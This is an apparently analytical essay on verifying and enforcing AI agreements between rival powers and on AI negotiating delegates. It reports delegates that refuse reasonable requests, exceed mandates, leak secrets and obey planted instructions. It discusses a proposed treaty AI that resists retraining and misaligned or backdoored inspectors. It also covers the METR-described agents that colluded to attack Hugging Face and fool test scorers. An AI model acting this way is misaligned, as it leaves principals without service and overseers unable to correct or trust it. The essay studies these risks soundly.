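Limits on chips become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

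Their agreement would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes verification harder. Governments would look for banned research by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Inspectors would also examine the permitted medium-sized training runs, because an unfamiliar method in one of them would be evidence of banned research. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is manageable, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

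That number is small enough for interviews, but a researcher can still think about a banned problem at home, and a government can tell its researchers what to say. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that states have failed for decades to agree on how to formally verify compliance with it. In biology, as in AI, private companies and governments are both involved, many countries have the skills, and most of the research also has peaceful uses.

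Interviews would also become less useful if AI systems took over the research. But those systems would need chips, so hardware checks would cover more of the research than they do now.

Scher and colleagues believe their plan would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they see no political will to do so. They acknowledge that a new approach to AI that needed far less computing power would defeat the plan, and that it is hard to predict how well verification would work. They also say that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to either tolerate that risk or abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

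### What a hidden 5% would be worth

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 about a race between an American and a Chinese developer, considers four ways to verify a deal.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Spies, hackers and satellites look for large training runs | A well-guarded site could escape them |
| Computing moratorium | Inspectors confirm that both sides' AI chips are off | It is extremely costly, and each side would suspect hidden clusters |
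| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Devices sealed in with the chips report what the chips are doing | Owners might tamper with the devices |
| AI lie detection | Officials answer questions about whether they are cheating | Today's lie detectors work badly, and politicians would resist better ones |

In the scenario, both sides would hide some chips, but this would matter little at first. A cluster with 5% of a country's earlier computing power could do AI research only about 5% as fast. If all declared chips were off, the side that was better at smuggling would eventually pull ahead, but small hidden data centres could not compete with declared ones that kept working under supervision.

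The 5% figure is plausible. A million unaccounted-for chips would be about 5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count, although nothing suggests that a single government has them all.

How soon the hidden 5% of the country's computing power could train whatever the whole could have trained at the start depends mostly on research elsewhere. If scientists kept publishing better algorithms at the usual pace, the operations needed would fall twentyfold in about 2.7 years, which would be enough. One extra advance as large as the transformer would reduce this to less than a year. But if research stopped everywhere else and the hidden project progressed at 5% of the usual speed, the same improvement would take about 55 years.

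Both figures are extremes, and they assume that research speed is proportional to computing power. A few brilliant researchers with a small cluster might do much better than 5%. Still, the gap between them suggests that the argument depends on the limits on research, which are the hardest part of the agreement to verify. Without those limits, a pause that tolerates hidden chips might be safe for a year or two, after which the two sides would have to keep lowering their threshold.

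### What AI could add

An AI inspector could judge whether an unfamiliar method counts as banned research. Ordinary software can't do this, although it can add up the operations in a training run. A language model in the neutral data centre could read the training code, the logs and the researchers' notes, and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". It could also sort through thousands of alarms and pass the few serious ones to people.

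As with a mediator's sessions, the two sides would have to limit the number of verdicts, because a rival could piece together secrets from thousands of them. They would also disagree about who may see the tests. The owner can prepare its data to pass if it knows the tests in advance, but if the other side keeps them secret, the owner can't be sure they won't extract its methods. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to prove that a secret test does only what the other side says it does, but acknowledge that such proofs may never be perfect.

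AI could also speed up the design of tamper-evident hardware, which shows visible damage if anyone interferes with it. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, AI systems are confident that sealed monitoring devices would work if both countries designed them together and supervised their installation. Faster design would help most with devices outside the chips, because chip factories would still have to produce any new chips. Engineers would also have to make sure that an AI-designed device has no hidden function, which could be difficult if they don't fully understand the design.

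The third use is in intelligence, where an AI could compare satellite images, electricity records and sales documents for far more buildings than human analysts could. But if it examined a million commercial buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads to follow, perhaps to find a single hidden cluster. Better analysis can reduce the error rate, but a small cluster with ordinary cooling may not give off a signal that distinguishes it. The rival could also use its own AI to plan how to hide the cluster.

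### Verifying the AI that verifies

If an AI inspector clears a data centre, the other side has to trust the inspector. In principle, both sides can check that it is the program they approved, using the same signed statements from the hardware that a mediator would use. Checking how it will behave is much harder because, like a mediator, it could contain a backdoor or be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended.

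Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that arms control is not ready to verify agreements about AI. They contrast AI with the missiles covered by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, and experts on both sides could check the measurement against an objective standard. No comparable measurement exists for an AI model. Researchers are trying to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Models can also behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if today's language models were making military decisions.

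Their case is strongest for AI systems that make decisions, such as autonomous weapons or an AI that enforces an agreement. It is weaker for chips, which inspectors can count much as they counted missiles. Harack and colleagues, who start from a more optimistic position, also expect data centres to become verifiable long before weapons do. Two rivals might therefore be able to verify a limit on training some years before they could verify an AI with the power to enforce it.

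Until then, the two sides could use AI inspectors only to decide when to call in human ones. Each side could send its own AI inspector into the neutral data centre to examine the same material. If a finding needed both inspectors to agree, a cheating country's inspector could block it, but if either could trigger the penalty, a dishonest one could invent a breach. Either could safely be allowed to call in human inspectors, much as an anomaly at a nuclear site leads to an investigation before anyone alleges a violation. The human inspectors would make some wasted visits, and the delay might matter if the hidden training run needed only a few weeks.

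## AI systems built to uphold an agreement

In the race between A and B, perfect verification would have shown B that A was breaking its promise but given B no way to stop it. Some researchers have therefore asked whether engineers could build an AI system that holds the parties to a promise even when one of them regrets it. Nobody has built such a system for two rivals, and the case for it rests on theory, legal proposals and scenarios.

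### Programs that read each other

Suppose A and B must each choose, once and at the same moment, whether to pause or race. The payoffs are invented, and A's is listed first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 1 each, although a joint pause would give them 3 each.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a solution. Each player submits a program that will move on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, pause. Otherwise, race." The programs match, so both pause. If A submits anything else, B's program races and A gets 1 at most. Neither player can gain by changing its program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The players don't need a court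 or future dealings with each other to sustain it.

This rule is brittle because one stray space would make two programs race even if both were written to cooperate. Better programs could try to prove what the other will do instead of comparing the text. But making programs readable still doesn't determine which deal the players get. In the original race over a prize of 100, A's program could demand 74 and race if B refuses. B would then do best with a program that accepts 26, because racing is worth only 25 to B. Another equally stable pair of programs would give A 46.

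Today's AI systems don't have readable code of this kind. A language model consists of weights, with no line that reads "pause if the other side pauses". Two rivals could easily confirm that they hold identical weights, but this wouldn't show them how the model will behave. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in an appendix to the scenario *AI 2027* that a developer can write down the rules it wants and train a model on them, but can't check whether the training worked. The model might follow the rules only as a means to some other goal or to look obedient, or it might have learned them in a form that fails in unfamiliar situations.

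Tennenholtz's game also assumes that the program's output is the player's move. But B's program could pause as agreed while B's government starts a training run on another cluster. Readable code would therefore help only if the program controlled everything relevant to the agreement, or if inspectors could monitor what it didn't control.

### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose an agent that loyally carries out its principal's instructions but refuses any action that would violate a named treaty. This proposal is closer to existing technology, and it adapts an earlier one for agents that obey domestic law. The treaty still binds the states, and the agent treats its text as a limit on its actions.

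One argument for AI agents built to uphold an agreement is that they would help states that intend to keep their word. Suppose states A and B agree to cap training runs, and B then tells an AI agent to produce the best possible model by spring. The agent works out that secretly breaking the cap would help and does so, although no official ordered it. A finds out and can't tell whether B's government was behind the breach. B can't prove its good faith as long as it uses agents that will break the law on its behalf.

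AI agents may also break treaties more readily than human officials. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that an agent has no career to lose and no foreign bank account to freeze, and that it is less likely to leak to the press. They cite experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

A treaty-following agent might use the kind of written reasoning that many models already produce before they answer. Suppose the treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and an official asks the agent to train two halves of a model, each with 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and then merge them. The check could go like this:

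1. The agent notices that the plan may conflict with the treaty.
2. It finds the clause on training runs and sets out the plausible readings. The halves could be two permitted runs or one banned run of 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>.
3. If the text doesn't settle the matter, the agent looks at other relevant law and at rulings by any tribunal the treaty has set up, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates the chance that the plan is a breach and compares this with the level of legal risk the treaty accepts.
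5. If the risk is too high, the agent refuses and may suggest another plan. Otherwise it carries on.

Doing this in full before every action would be slow and expensive. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could run the full check only in doubtful cases, much as people consult a lawyer only when they are unsure. They also suggest that agents could instead look up how other agents handled a similar case.

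The risk threshold in step four matters more for an AI than for a human official, because one agent may make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. If the treaty accepts a 1% risk of a breach per action, an agent that takes 10,000 actions just inside that limit would commit about 100 breaches. A government could also exploit the threshold by giving its agents many tasks that are each probably legal.

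Companies can't conclude treaties, but Maas and Olasunkanmi think rival developers could train their agents on a shared code of conduct, which might forbid sabotage or corporate espionage. The code would lack the legal force of a treaty, though the agents would follow it as they would a treaty.

### Who decides what the treaty means

By default, the agent would interpret the agreement using the rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lawyers and judges also use. An interpreter reads the words in good faith and gives them their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers later agreements between the parties and how they have applied the treaty. If the meaning is still unclear, the interpreter may consult the records of the negotiations. The United States never ratified the Convention, but its State Department accepts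 that these rules reflect customary law.

In the example, the treaty's purpose would probably determine how the cap applies. If the preamble says that the cap exists to prevent more capable models, two halves that will be merged should count as one run. The loophole would be easier to exploit if the treaty gave only the number. Because AI agents can read very long documents quickly, negotiators could also write much more detailed treaties that rule out the obvious tricks in advance. But they would first have to agree on all that detail, and longer texts can contain more contradictions.

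The Convention doesn't specify who may interpret a treaty, so it doesn't exclude an AI. But an agent's reading would govern only its own behaviour and wouldn't bind the other state. The two sides' agents could read the same sentence differently, especially if each works from its own language version or follows its own country's courts. Language models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, so each agent might favour the reading that suits its government. A joint tribunal could resolve such disputes, and Maas and Olasunkanmi want independent human experts to have final authority.

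Either government might also tamper with the evidence. How states have applied a treaty affects how it is interpreted, and an agent may learn about that practice from the internet. In 2025, researchers found that a pro-Russian network was publishing as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. A state could use the same method to invent a history of how other states have applied a treaty. The simplest defence is to let agents consult only a closed set of records that both sides have authenticated.

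Current models are better at legal writing than at legal reasoning. In one experiment, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a contest in which law students argue an international case. The arguments received average to superior scores, but judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe how to identify a rule of customary law but then failed to use that method. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that today's agents are too unreliable for their proposal.

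### Whether the rival's agents really follow it

Each state would want proof that the other's agents follow the treaty. Both could publish the instructions their agents run on, as several AI companies already do. They could also test the agents together on hard cases until both were satisfied with the answers. It then wouldn't matter much whether an agent reasons like a human judge, as long as both states could predict and accept its conclusions.

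A state could publish one set of instructions and run its agents on another. The sealed hardware that a mediator would need might rule this out on declared machines, but not on undeclared ones. Tests can also mislead, since some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A very capable agent might also justify a breach so skilfully that no human lawyer could find the flaw.

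The treaty would have to specify which agents it covers. If it covers only the defence ministry's agents, the government can give the banned work to another department or to a private company. If it covers every agent in the country, somebody has to check them all. Treaty-following AI would spare governments from showing foreign inspectors every order they give their agents, but inspectors would still have to look for agents that follow no treaty.

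An agent might break the treaty despite its training, and its government could then deny responsibility because no official had made the decision. To prevent this, Maas and Olasunkanmi recommend writing into the treaty that the agent's acts count as the state's own. Under widely accepted rules on state responsibility, a state answers for conduct under its effective control, and a government can halt its agent at any time by cutting off its computing power.

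Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object to the mechanism itself. A language model predicts the next piece of text, so a model that reasons its way to "I refuse" has produced a likely sentence and might produce a different one another time. They regard this as elaborate prompting rather than a structural constraint. In their view, the real limits on an agent come from the software around it, namely the permissions that control which systems it can reach and the sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) in which it works.

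Ordinary software can enforce the numerical limits in an agreement, as it can those in a delegate's mandate. But the vaguer clauses would still depend on how the agent interprets them, because software permissions can't cover questions such as whether two merged halves count as one training run.

Neither kind of limit binds the state that installed it. B's government can issue new credentials, retrain the agent, or replace it with one that was never given the treaty. The limits protect B against its own agents but do little for A if B's leaders change their minds, which was the original commitment problem.

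### A successor built by both sides

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a more radical design, in which both rivals give up the power to change their minds. The two sides jointly build a new AI that replaces their existing AI systems. In one version, its overriding aim is to enforce the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this step impossible today. They expect it to be easy once somebody knows how to align a superintelligence (give it the goals its makers intend), because training an AI to follow a treaty would be no harder than training it to follow any other document.

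Both countries then commit to the new AI through their hardware. Factories make tamper-evident chips that can run only the treaty AI, and each country replaces its old chips in stages, starting with the most important. The two countries move at a similar pace so that neither has a chance to break the agreement while the other is exposed. They don't have to replace every chip, because once most of a country's computing power runs the treaty AI, its leaders would have to defeat their own infrastructure before attacking anyone else. The new systems would also be required to search for hidden data centres in their own country.

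Kokotajlo and colleagues illustrate this with a side that defects when the replacement is 30% complete. Say that each side's AI infrastructure has a strength of 100. The defector keeps 70 and faces its own 30, which now enforce the treaty, plus the rival's full 100. Before the replacement began, the odds were 100 to 100, and now they are 70 to 130. The same sum for other stages, and for a defector that started out twice as strong as its rival, gives these figures:

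| Share replaced on both sides | Equal sides: defector against the rest | Defector twice as strong: defector against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 to 100 | 200 to 100 |
| 10% | 90 to 110 | 180 to 120 |
| 30% | 70 to 130 | 140 to 160 |
| 50% | 50 to 150 | 100 to 200 |
| 80% | 20 to 180 | 40 to 260 |

If the two sides are equally strong, defection becomes less attractive from the first day. A side that is twice as strong keeps its advantage until 25% of the chips have changed over, so the early weeks are dangerous for the weaker side. Past the halfway point, no lead is large enough to preserve that advantage, because most of the stronger side's infrastructure would be used against it.

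These figures assume that the treaty AI can fight. The defector owns the buildings and the power supply, so it might switch off the replaced chips before it moves. With 30% of its chips replaced, a defector as strong as its rival would then face odds of 70 to 100, which are still worse than at the start. A defector twice as strong would have 140 against 100, and would keep an advantage until half its chips had been replaced. If it was ten times as strong, it would keep its advantage until 90% had been replaced. A weaker rival would therefore want the treaty AI to control its own power supply, or some weapons, which is much more than most governments would think they were accepting when they agreed to replace their chips.

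### Whether the premises hold

The plan works only if alignment is solved and both sides know that it is. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that developers can now say only that a model seems to be following its rules so far. That may be enough for a chatbot that its maker can withdraw, but not for a system that resists retraining, because its makers couldn't correct a mistake they discovered later.

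The plan also needs a successor without a hidden flaw. If human engineers can't fully understand the design, each country has to rely on its own AI to check the other AI's work. This gives reasonable protection against a flaw that would favour one country, since the other country's AI has a reason to look for it, but none against a flaw that benefits both AI systems. In one ending of *AI 2027*, for example, two misaligned systems design a successor that serves their own interests.

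Observing the replacement looks easier, since inspectors can count chips at declared sites. But they would also have to confirm that the new chips run nothing else. Fully examining a chip destroys it, so they could take apart only a random sample, and they would need to know what a fault looked like. The old chips would also have to be destroyed, or a defector could put them back.

Speed is another difficulty, because factories would normally need several years to make enough new chips. In the scenario, the whole exchange takes several months because superintelligent systems run the factories. Two rivals who needed the treaty to avoid building superintelligence couldn't use this method, because it requires superintelligence.

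### Could AI systems build a lasting settlement?

*Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative 2026 essay by its own description, argues more generally that powerful AI systems could construct agreements that hold. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, in which a rising power and a declining one drift into war. The essay credits the basic idea to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. It predicts that a long competition for control of the future will end when either one actor outgrows all the others, or nobody can be sure of winning and everyone prefers to negotiate.

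The argument starts from Fearon's and Powell's explanations of why rivals fail to reach deals that both would prefer. Rivals lack an enforcer that can detect and punish a breach and safely receive both sides' secrets. Within a country, the state enforces contracts. Groups of states have sometimes created an enforcer over themselves, as the American states did when they gave military power to a federal government, and as the members of the European Union did to a lesser degree. Rival great powers have never trusted an institution with enough power to bind them all. The essay proposes that an AI in control of weapons could fill this role, because it might come with strong guarantees that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely.

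The historical examples show that states can create an enforcer, which is all the essay's argument strictly requires of them. Whether an enforcer will last is less clear from these cases, since the American union needed a civil war to hold it together and Britain left the European Union by giving notice. The examples are also limited because neither union began between rivals that were preparing for war with each other.

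The AI systems must then be able to construct the deal and, separately, humans must trust them. The essay considers several ways the first condition could fail. A government might forbid its AI systems to bargain, but its leaders could get around this by using other systems or bargaining themselves. Opposed goals wouldn't usually prevent a deal either, since a lottery like Powell's would still be better for both sides than a destructive fight.

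The exception is a side that values its rival's losses for their own sake. If A and B each counted every point the other lost as a point gained, the 15 that each loses by racing would cancel out and there would be no surplus to share. The essay calls this case contrived. That seems right for most companies but less certain for governments that have long hated each other.

In the most serious failure case, the two sides never solve the information problem. Inspecting a model's weights doesn't show how it will behave, a jointly trained successor could contain sabotage, and every method of verification needs verifying in turn. The author replies that the two sides need only enough verification to prefer the deal to the alternative. AI systems could inspect each other's weights, train a successor together, or keep weights in joint custody so that neither side can run them alone. The author guesses,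 but isn't confident, that sufficiently powerful systems could achieve enough verification.

The worked example shows how much "enough" might be. B gets 40 from a deal and 25 from racing, while A gets 60 and 45. If a rigged settlement would leave the side it was rigged against with nothing, B should accept a deal as long as the chance of rigging is below 37.5%, and A as long as it is below 25%. So the essay is right that certainty isn't necessary. But an enforcer with weapons could do far more harm than a lost race. If a rigged settlement were worth −60 to the side it was rigged against, the limits would fall to 15% for B and 12.5% for A.

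Even if such settlements are possible, they could come too late. The essay doesn't predict when they might happen. It suggests that a billion trustworthy AI systems of merely human ability might be enough, but also that building the deals and the trust could take so long that one actor gains a decisive advantage first. A reader objected in a comment that rising stakes might push frightened rivals into war before they can settle.

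### Commitments made too early

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, shows how the power to commit can also prevent a deal. The model starts from Tennenholtz's programs but drops the assumption that both players choose at the same time. Its AI agents can bind themselves step by step before the talks, while still uncertain about what the other has done. One agent might commit to demanding at least 50% of a disputed resource while the other commits to demanding 70%. Because both commitments are fully credible, conflict is then certain.

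The race shows why a rational agent might take this risk. Suppose each delegate can either stay flexible or commit to a hard demand before the talks, 70 for A and 50 for B. If both stay flexible, A gets 60 of the 100 available and B gets 40. If only one commits, the other gives way. If both commit, their demands total 120, which is more than is available, so they race.

| | B flexible | B commits to 50 |
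|---|---|---|
| A flexible | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |
| A commits to 70 | 70, 30 | 45, 25 |

If A commits, it gains 10 when B is flexible and loses 5 when B has also committed. Committing is therefore the better choice for A unless it thinks the chance that B has committed is above two thirds, and the same threshold applies to B. If each thinks the other is equally likely to commit or stay flexible, both will commit, and they will race even though the bargaining range is 30 points wide.

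Better communication doesn't reliably help. If B learns in time that A has committed, B should give way, so B might refuse to listen, to make A's commitment useless. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because A may do the same. The model also doesn't assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, in which each would have correctly anticipated the other. Two AI systems that have never bargained before could easily misjudge each other.

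One remedy is a conditional commitment, in which an agent locks in a demand together with a second rule that applies only if the two sides' demands turn out to be incompatible. In the race, each delegate might promise to fall back on 60 to 40 if the other had made the same promise. Each could keep its demand against a flexible opponent, and both would avoid the race. Developers might also include a norm of even-handed bargaining in their models' published rules, where the other side could check it.

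DiGiovanni's model assumes that agents have no private information and make only promises that everyone can verify. It leaves out reputation and the human developers' choices. Today's delegates can't make verifiable promises. The other designs need that ability, but the danger would come with it. Rivals would do well to agree on how their systems may commit before either side has one that can do this.

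### Agreements nobody can undo

An enforcer that never weakens could also preserve a bad agreement forever. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that small agreements would quickly grow into comprehensive ones, because any party that likes the terms would rather permanently take its share of military power out of contention than leave the balance open to challenge. One AI would then hold all military power and, unlike earlier empires, wouldn't die or face outside rivals. The settlement might also extend to culture and ideas if the parties wanted to make those permanent too.

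The terms of such an agreement would reflect who held power when it was signed. *Freeing Thucydides* warns that if AI systems are loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could divide the world among themselves and make the division permanent. People who took no part in the talks would not be able to renegotiate the terms later.

An early agreement might be fairer than a late one. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sketches a scenario in which the United States and China agree to share at least some future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. AI systems that let each side bind itself would help enforce the deal, and the result would be a more pluralistic world. The paper's worked example supports agreeing early, because the most that side B can hope for falls from 55 today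 to 25 once side A has pulled ahead. But rivals who sign early also know less about what they are signing.

An expiry date wouldn't fully solve the problem. If the agreement lapsed after twenty years, the side that expected to be stronger by then would prepare for that date, and the other might prefer to act beforehand. A clause that lets both governments amend the treaty together would be safer, since neither could use it alone. But the AI enforcing the treaty would have to accept the amendment, and if it were designed to ignore later orders and retraining, it would need a way to tell a genuine joint decision from one that a single government had forced or forged.

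## Whether a negotiating AI serves its own side

Someone has to negotiate an agreement before anyone can enforce it. If AI delegates do the negotiating, each side needs to know whether its own delegate served its interests.

### Why delegates are hard to judge

A principal uses an agent because the agent knows more or can do more, which also means the principal can't fully judge the agent's work. For example, a government that doesn't know how far its rival would give way can't be sure its negotiator got the best deal available. Economists call these difficulties principal-agent problems, and courts have spent centuries working out what an agent owes the person it acts for. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies both the economics and the law to AI. The usual remedies are to reward good results, monitor the agent and punish disloyalty. Kolt argues that these may not work well for AI agents,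 because they make decisions that nobody can fully interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how easily people can miss that an AI agent has negotiated poorly for them. Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees without checking back with them. In two of four parallel markets, each employee had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Officials would read a treaty much more carefully than these employees read their deals, but they couldn't tell from the text what the other side would have conceded.

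### Writing the mandate

A mandate has to cover the delegate's goals, its limits, what it may disclose and when it must ask for approval. Suppose a developer tells its delegate to negotiate a six-month pause in training that binds both the developer and a rival. The delegate may accept six months or more, must ask before accepting anything between four and six, and must refuse anything shorter. It may offer inspections of one data centre, but it must not reveal how far the developer's training has got.

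The rival then offers a nine-month pause and a joint safety team if the two companies exchange safety test results. The mandate doesn't mention test results. The offer looks better than what the directors asked for, but their company's results might show the rival how far its training has got.

An AI delegate with a narrow mandate will refuse any deal outside it, so the company may lose the best deal available. If the delegate is instead free to accept whatever serves the company, it may sign, and the directors may discover that it has given away the secret they most wanted to keep. A narrow mandate also helps in bargaining, because the rival gains nothing by pressing a delegate that has no power to concede.

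The delegate could also ask the directors before accepting an outside offer. As an invented example, suppose it is right 80% of the time when it thinks such an offer is better, and the company gains 10 from a good offer and loses 60 from a bad one. If the delegate accepts these offers alone, the company can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4. If it asks, and the directors accept every good offer and reject every bad one, the company can expect 8, minus any loss from the delay. If that loss is 2, asking is clearly better. But if the delegate is right 98% of the time, its mistakes lose the company only 1.2 on average, less than the delay would, so the company would do better to let it decide alone.

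The calculation assumes that the directors recognise every bad offer. If they miss half of the bad offers, asking them is worth 8 − 6 − 2 = 0, no better than refusing everything. Directors may also stop paying attention if they are asked too often. *Trustworthy agents* reports that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval, so Anthropic's coding agent can present a whole plan for approval at the start. A board could likewise approve several packages of terms before the talks, although the rival might offer something that fits none of them.

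Experiments show the same trade-off between safety and usefulness. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 leading models that had to represent one person, the principal, while talking to another. Nine failed their principal in fewer than 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mainly because they refused their principal's reasonable requests. Better instructions and further training reduced either leaks or refusals, but increased the other. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills, though these results do little to promote such agents.

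The limit a principal sets can also affect how hard its delegate bargains. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell cars, electronics and houses. Buyer agents with larger budgets gave in sooner and got smaller discounts, even though their instructions were to get the lowest price. A principal might therefore give its delegate a stricter limit than its real one, and require the delegate to ask before rejecting an offer that narrowly misses the stricter limit.

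### Misunderstanding what the principal wants

A delegate can follow every instruction and still misunderstand its principal's interests. In Project Deal, an agent bought an employee exactly the same kind of snowboard he already owned. Claude had interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes, and the agents couldn't ask questions afterward. A government could brief its delegate for weeks, but its ministries may want incompatible things, and the government may not know some of its priorities until it has to choose between them.

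An AI negotiator may get poor terms even when it knows exactly what its side wants. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* gave four models a precise measure of how much each outcome was worth to the user. The models completed nearly every purchase but captured almost none of the available value. GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor pushed for a better price in 95% of tasks. The other three bargained diligently in about 90% of tasks but still got poor results. A minister who read their transcripts would see that diligence and might not suspect that better terms were available.

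The models all faced the same seller model and bargained over a single price, so the result may not hold for a treaty with many issues. But it suggests that principals need to check outcomes as well as effort.

### Exceeding the mandate

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) provides some evidence on how often AI delegates exceed an explicit mandate, a question the earlier experiments on negotiation skill left open. Seventeen open-weight models (ones anyone can download) negotiated over refunds, rent, bills and used goods. Each could accept offers above a threshold on its own, could never accept offers below a lower limit, and had to ask its principal about anything in between. Some also had documents they could share only with permission. In 30% of situations, the principal tightened the limit during the talks.

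Liu counted a negotiation as faithful if the delegate reached the right outcome without breaking its limits, acting without approval or revealing secrets. When no acceptable deal existed, the right outcome was to walk away. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Faithful | Accepted terms below the limit | Acted without required approval | Revealed the limit | Obeyed a planted instruction |
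|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | 75% | 1% | 10% | 2% | 25% |
| Gemma-4-12B (Google) | 62% | 2% | 9% | 17% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 50% | 5% | 4% | 33% | 35% |
| Granite-4.2-30B (IBM) | 40% | 1% | 2% | 48% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 38% | 3% | 13% | 18% | 30% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B (Nvidia) | 6% | 3% | 20% | 80% | 40% |

The last column covers only negotiations in which the other side planted an instruction. Across all 17 models, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach. Pressure explains only part of this. Even when the other side was cooperative, models were faithful in only 38% of negotiations on average. After a principal tightened its limit, 13% of the agreements satisfied only the old limit. This would worry a government, since ministers often change their instructions during talks.

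Liu tested one model with an ordinary program that checked binding steps. The program removed nearly all unauthorised agreements but had no effect on leaks because it didn't read the messages. A stricter prompt, borrowed from Li and Shi's work, reduced breaches but also cut that model's deal rate from 59% to 26%.

The results concern small consumer disputes, and Liu didn't test the best commercial models. The models that could reason at length before answering had that ability switched off or set low. Newer systems may do much better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model stays within its authorised scope more reliably than its predecessor. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the tests didn't involve negotiating for a state.

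### Manipulation by the other side

Most of the models Liu tested were better at respecting their principal's limit than at keeping it secret. In one negotiation, the best model, Gemma-4-26B, asked an internet provider for a $165 credit, then threatened a formal complaint unless it got at least $145, which was its principal's limit. The provider agreed to $145.

Liu tested the effect of such a slip with a simple negotiating program that captured 70% of the available value on average. When the program added one sentence revealing its limit, it captured nothing. Liu's simulated opponent exploited every revealed limit perfectly. Today's models often fail to do this, but a rival government's negotiators probably would exploit a revealed limit.

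Instructions planted in the other side's messages were the most effective tactic, raising the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points on average. False deadlines and invented legal limits made almost no difference. Pressure worked better in *Loyal Agents* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.5, a commercial model, changed its financial advice in response to fake endorsements and false urgency. The same model disclosed its user's budget and lease requirements in a rental negotiation, so the problem isn't confined to small open models.

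These attacks are cruder than what a state could prepare. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists planted instructions much better than its predecessor. But a rival that knew which model it would face would have months to look for weaknesses, and would need only one that worked during the negotiation.

### Collusion between delegates

In the worst case, the two delegates cooperate against their principals. The clearest evidence that AI agents can coordinate without permission comes from a security test in July 2026, in which OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes more than a thousand of the agents communicating through an improvised message board. Hundreds then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that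 hosts AI models. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

These agents weren't negotiators, and they all worked for one developer. Many also shared the aim of fooling the software that scored their tests. Rival delegates would have opposing instructions, so the incident is weak evidence of how likely they are to collude. It does show that a developer's intention to keep agents apart may not be enough, and that agents may join a common project even when they recognise it is outside their task.

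Rival AI delegates could acquire a shared aim through training. If both developers reward their models for closing deals, both delegates benefit from a vague clause that each government will read in its own favour. They could leave the clause vague just by not raising a question that could end the talks, without planning a betrayal or exchanging secret messages.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, cite research in which competing agents drifted into cooperation without being instructed to. Two principals might want this from their negotiators. But *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between agents, cautions that better coordination could also make agreements between AI systems harder for people to oversee or interrupt.

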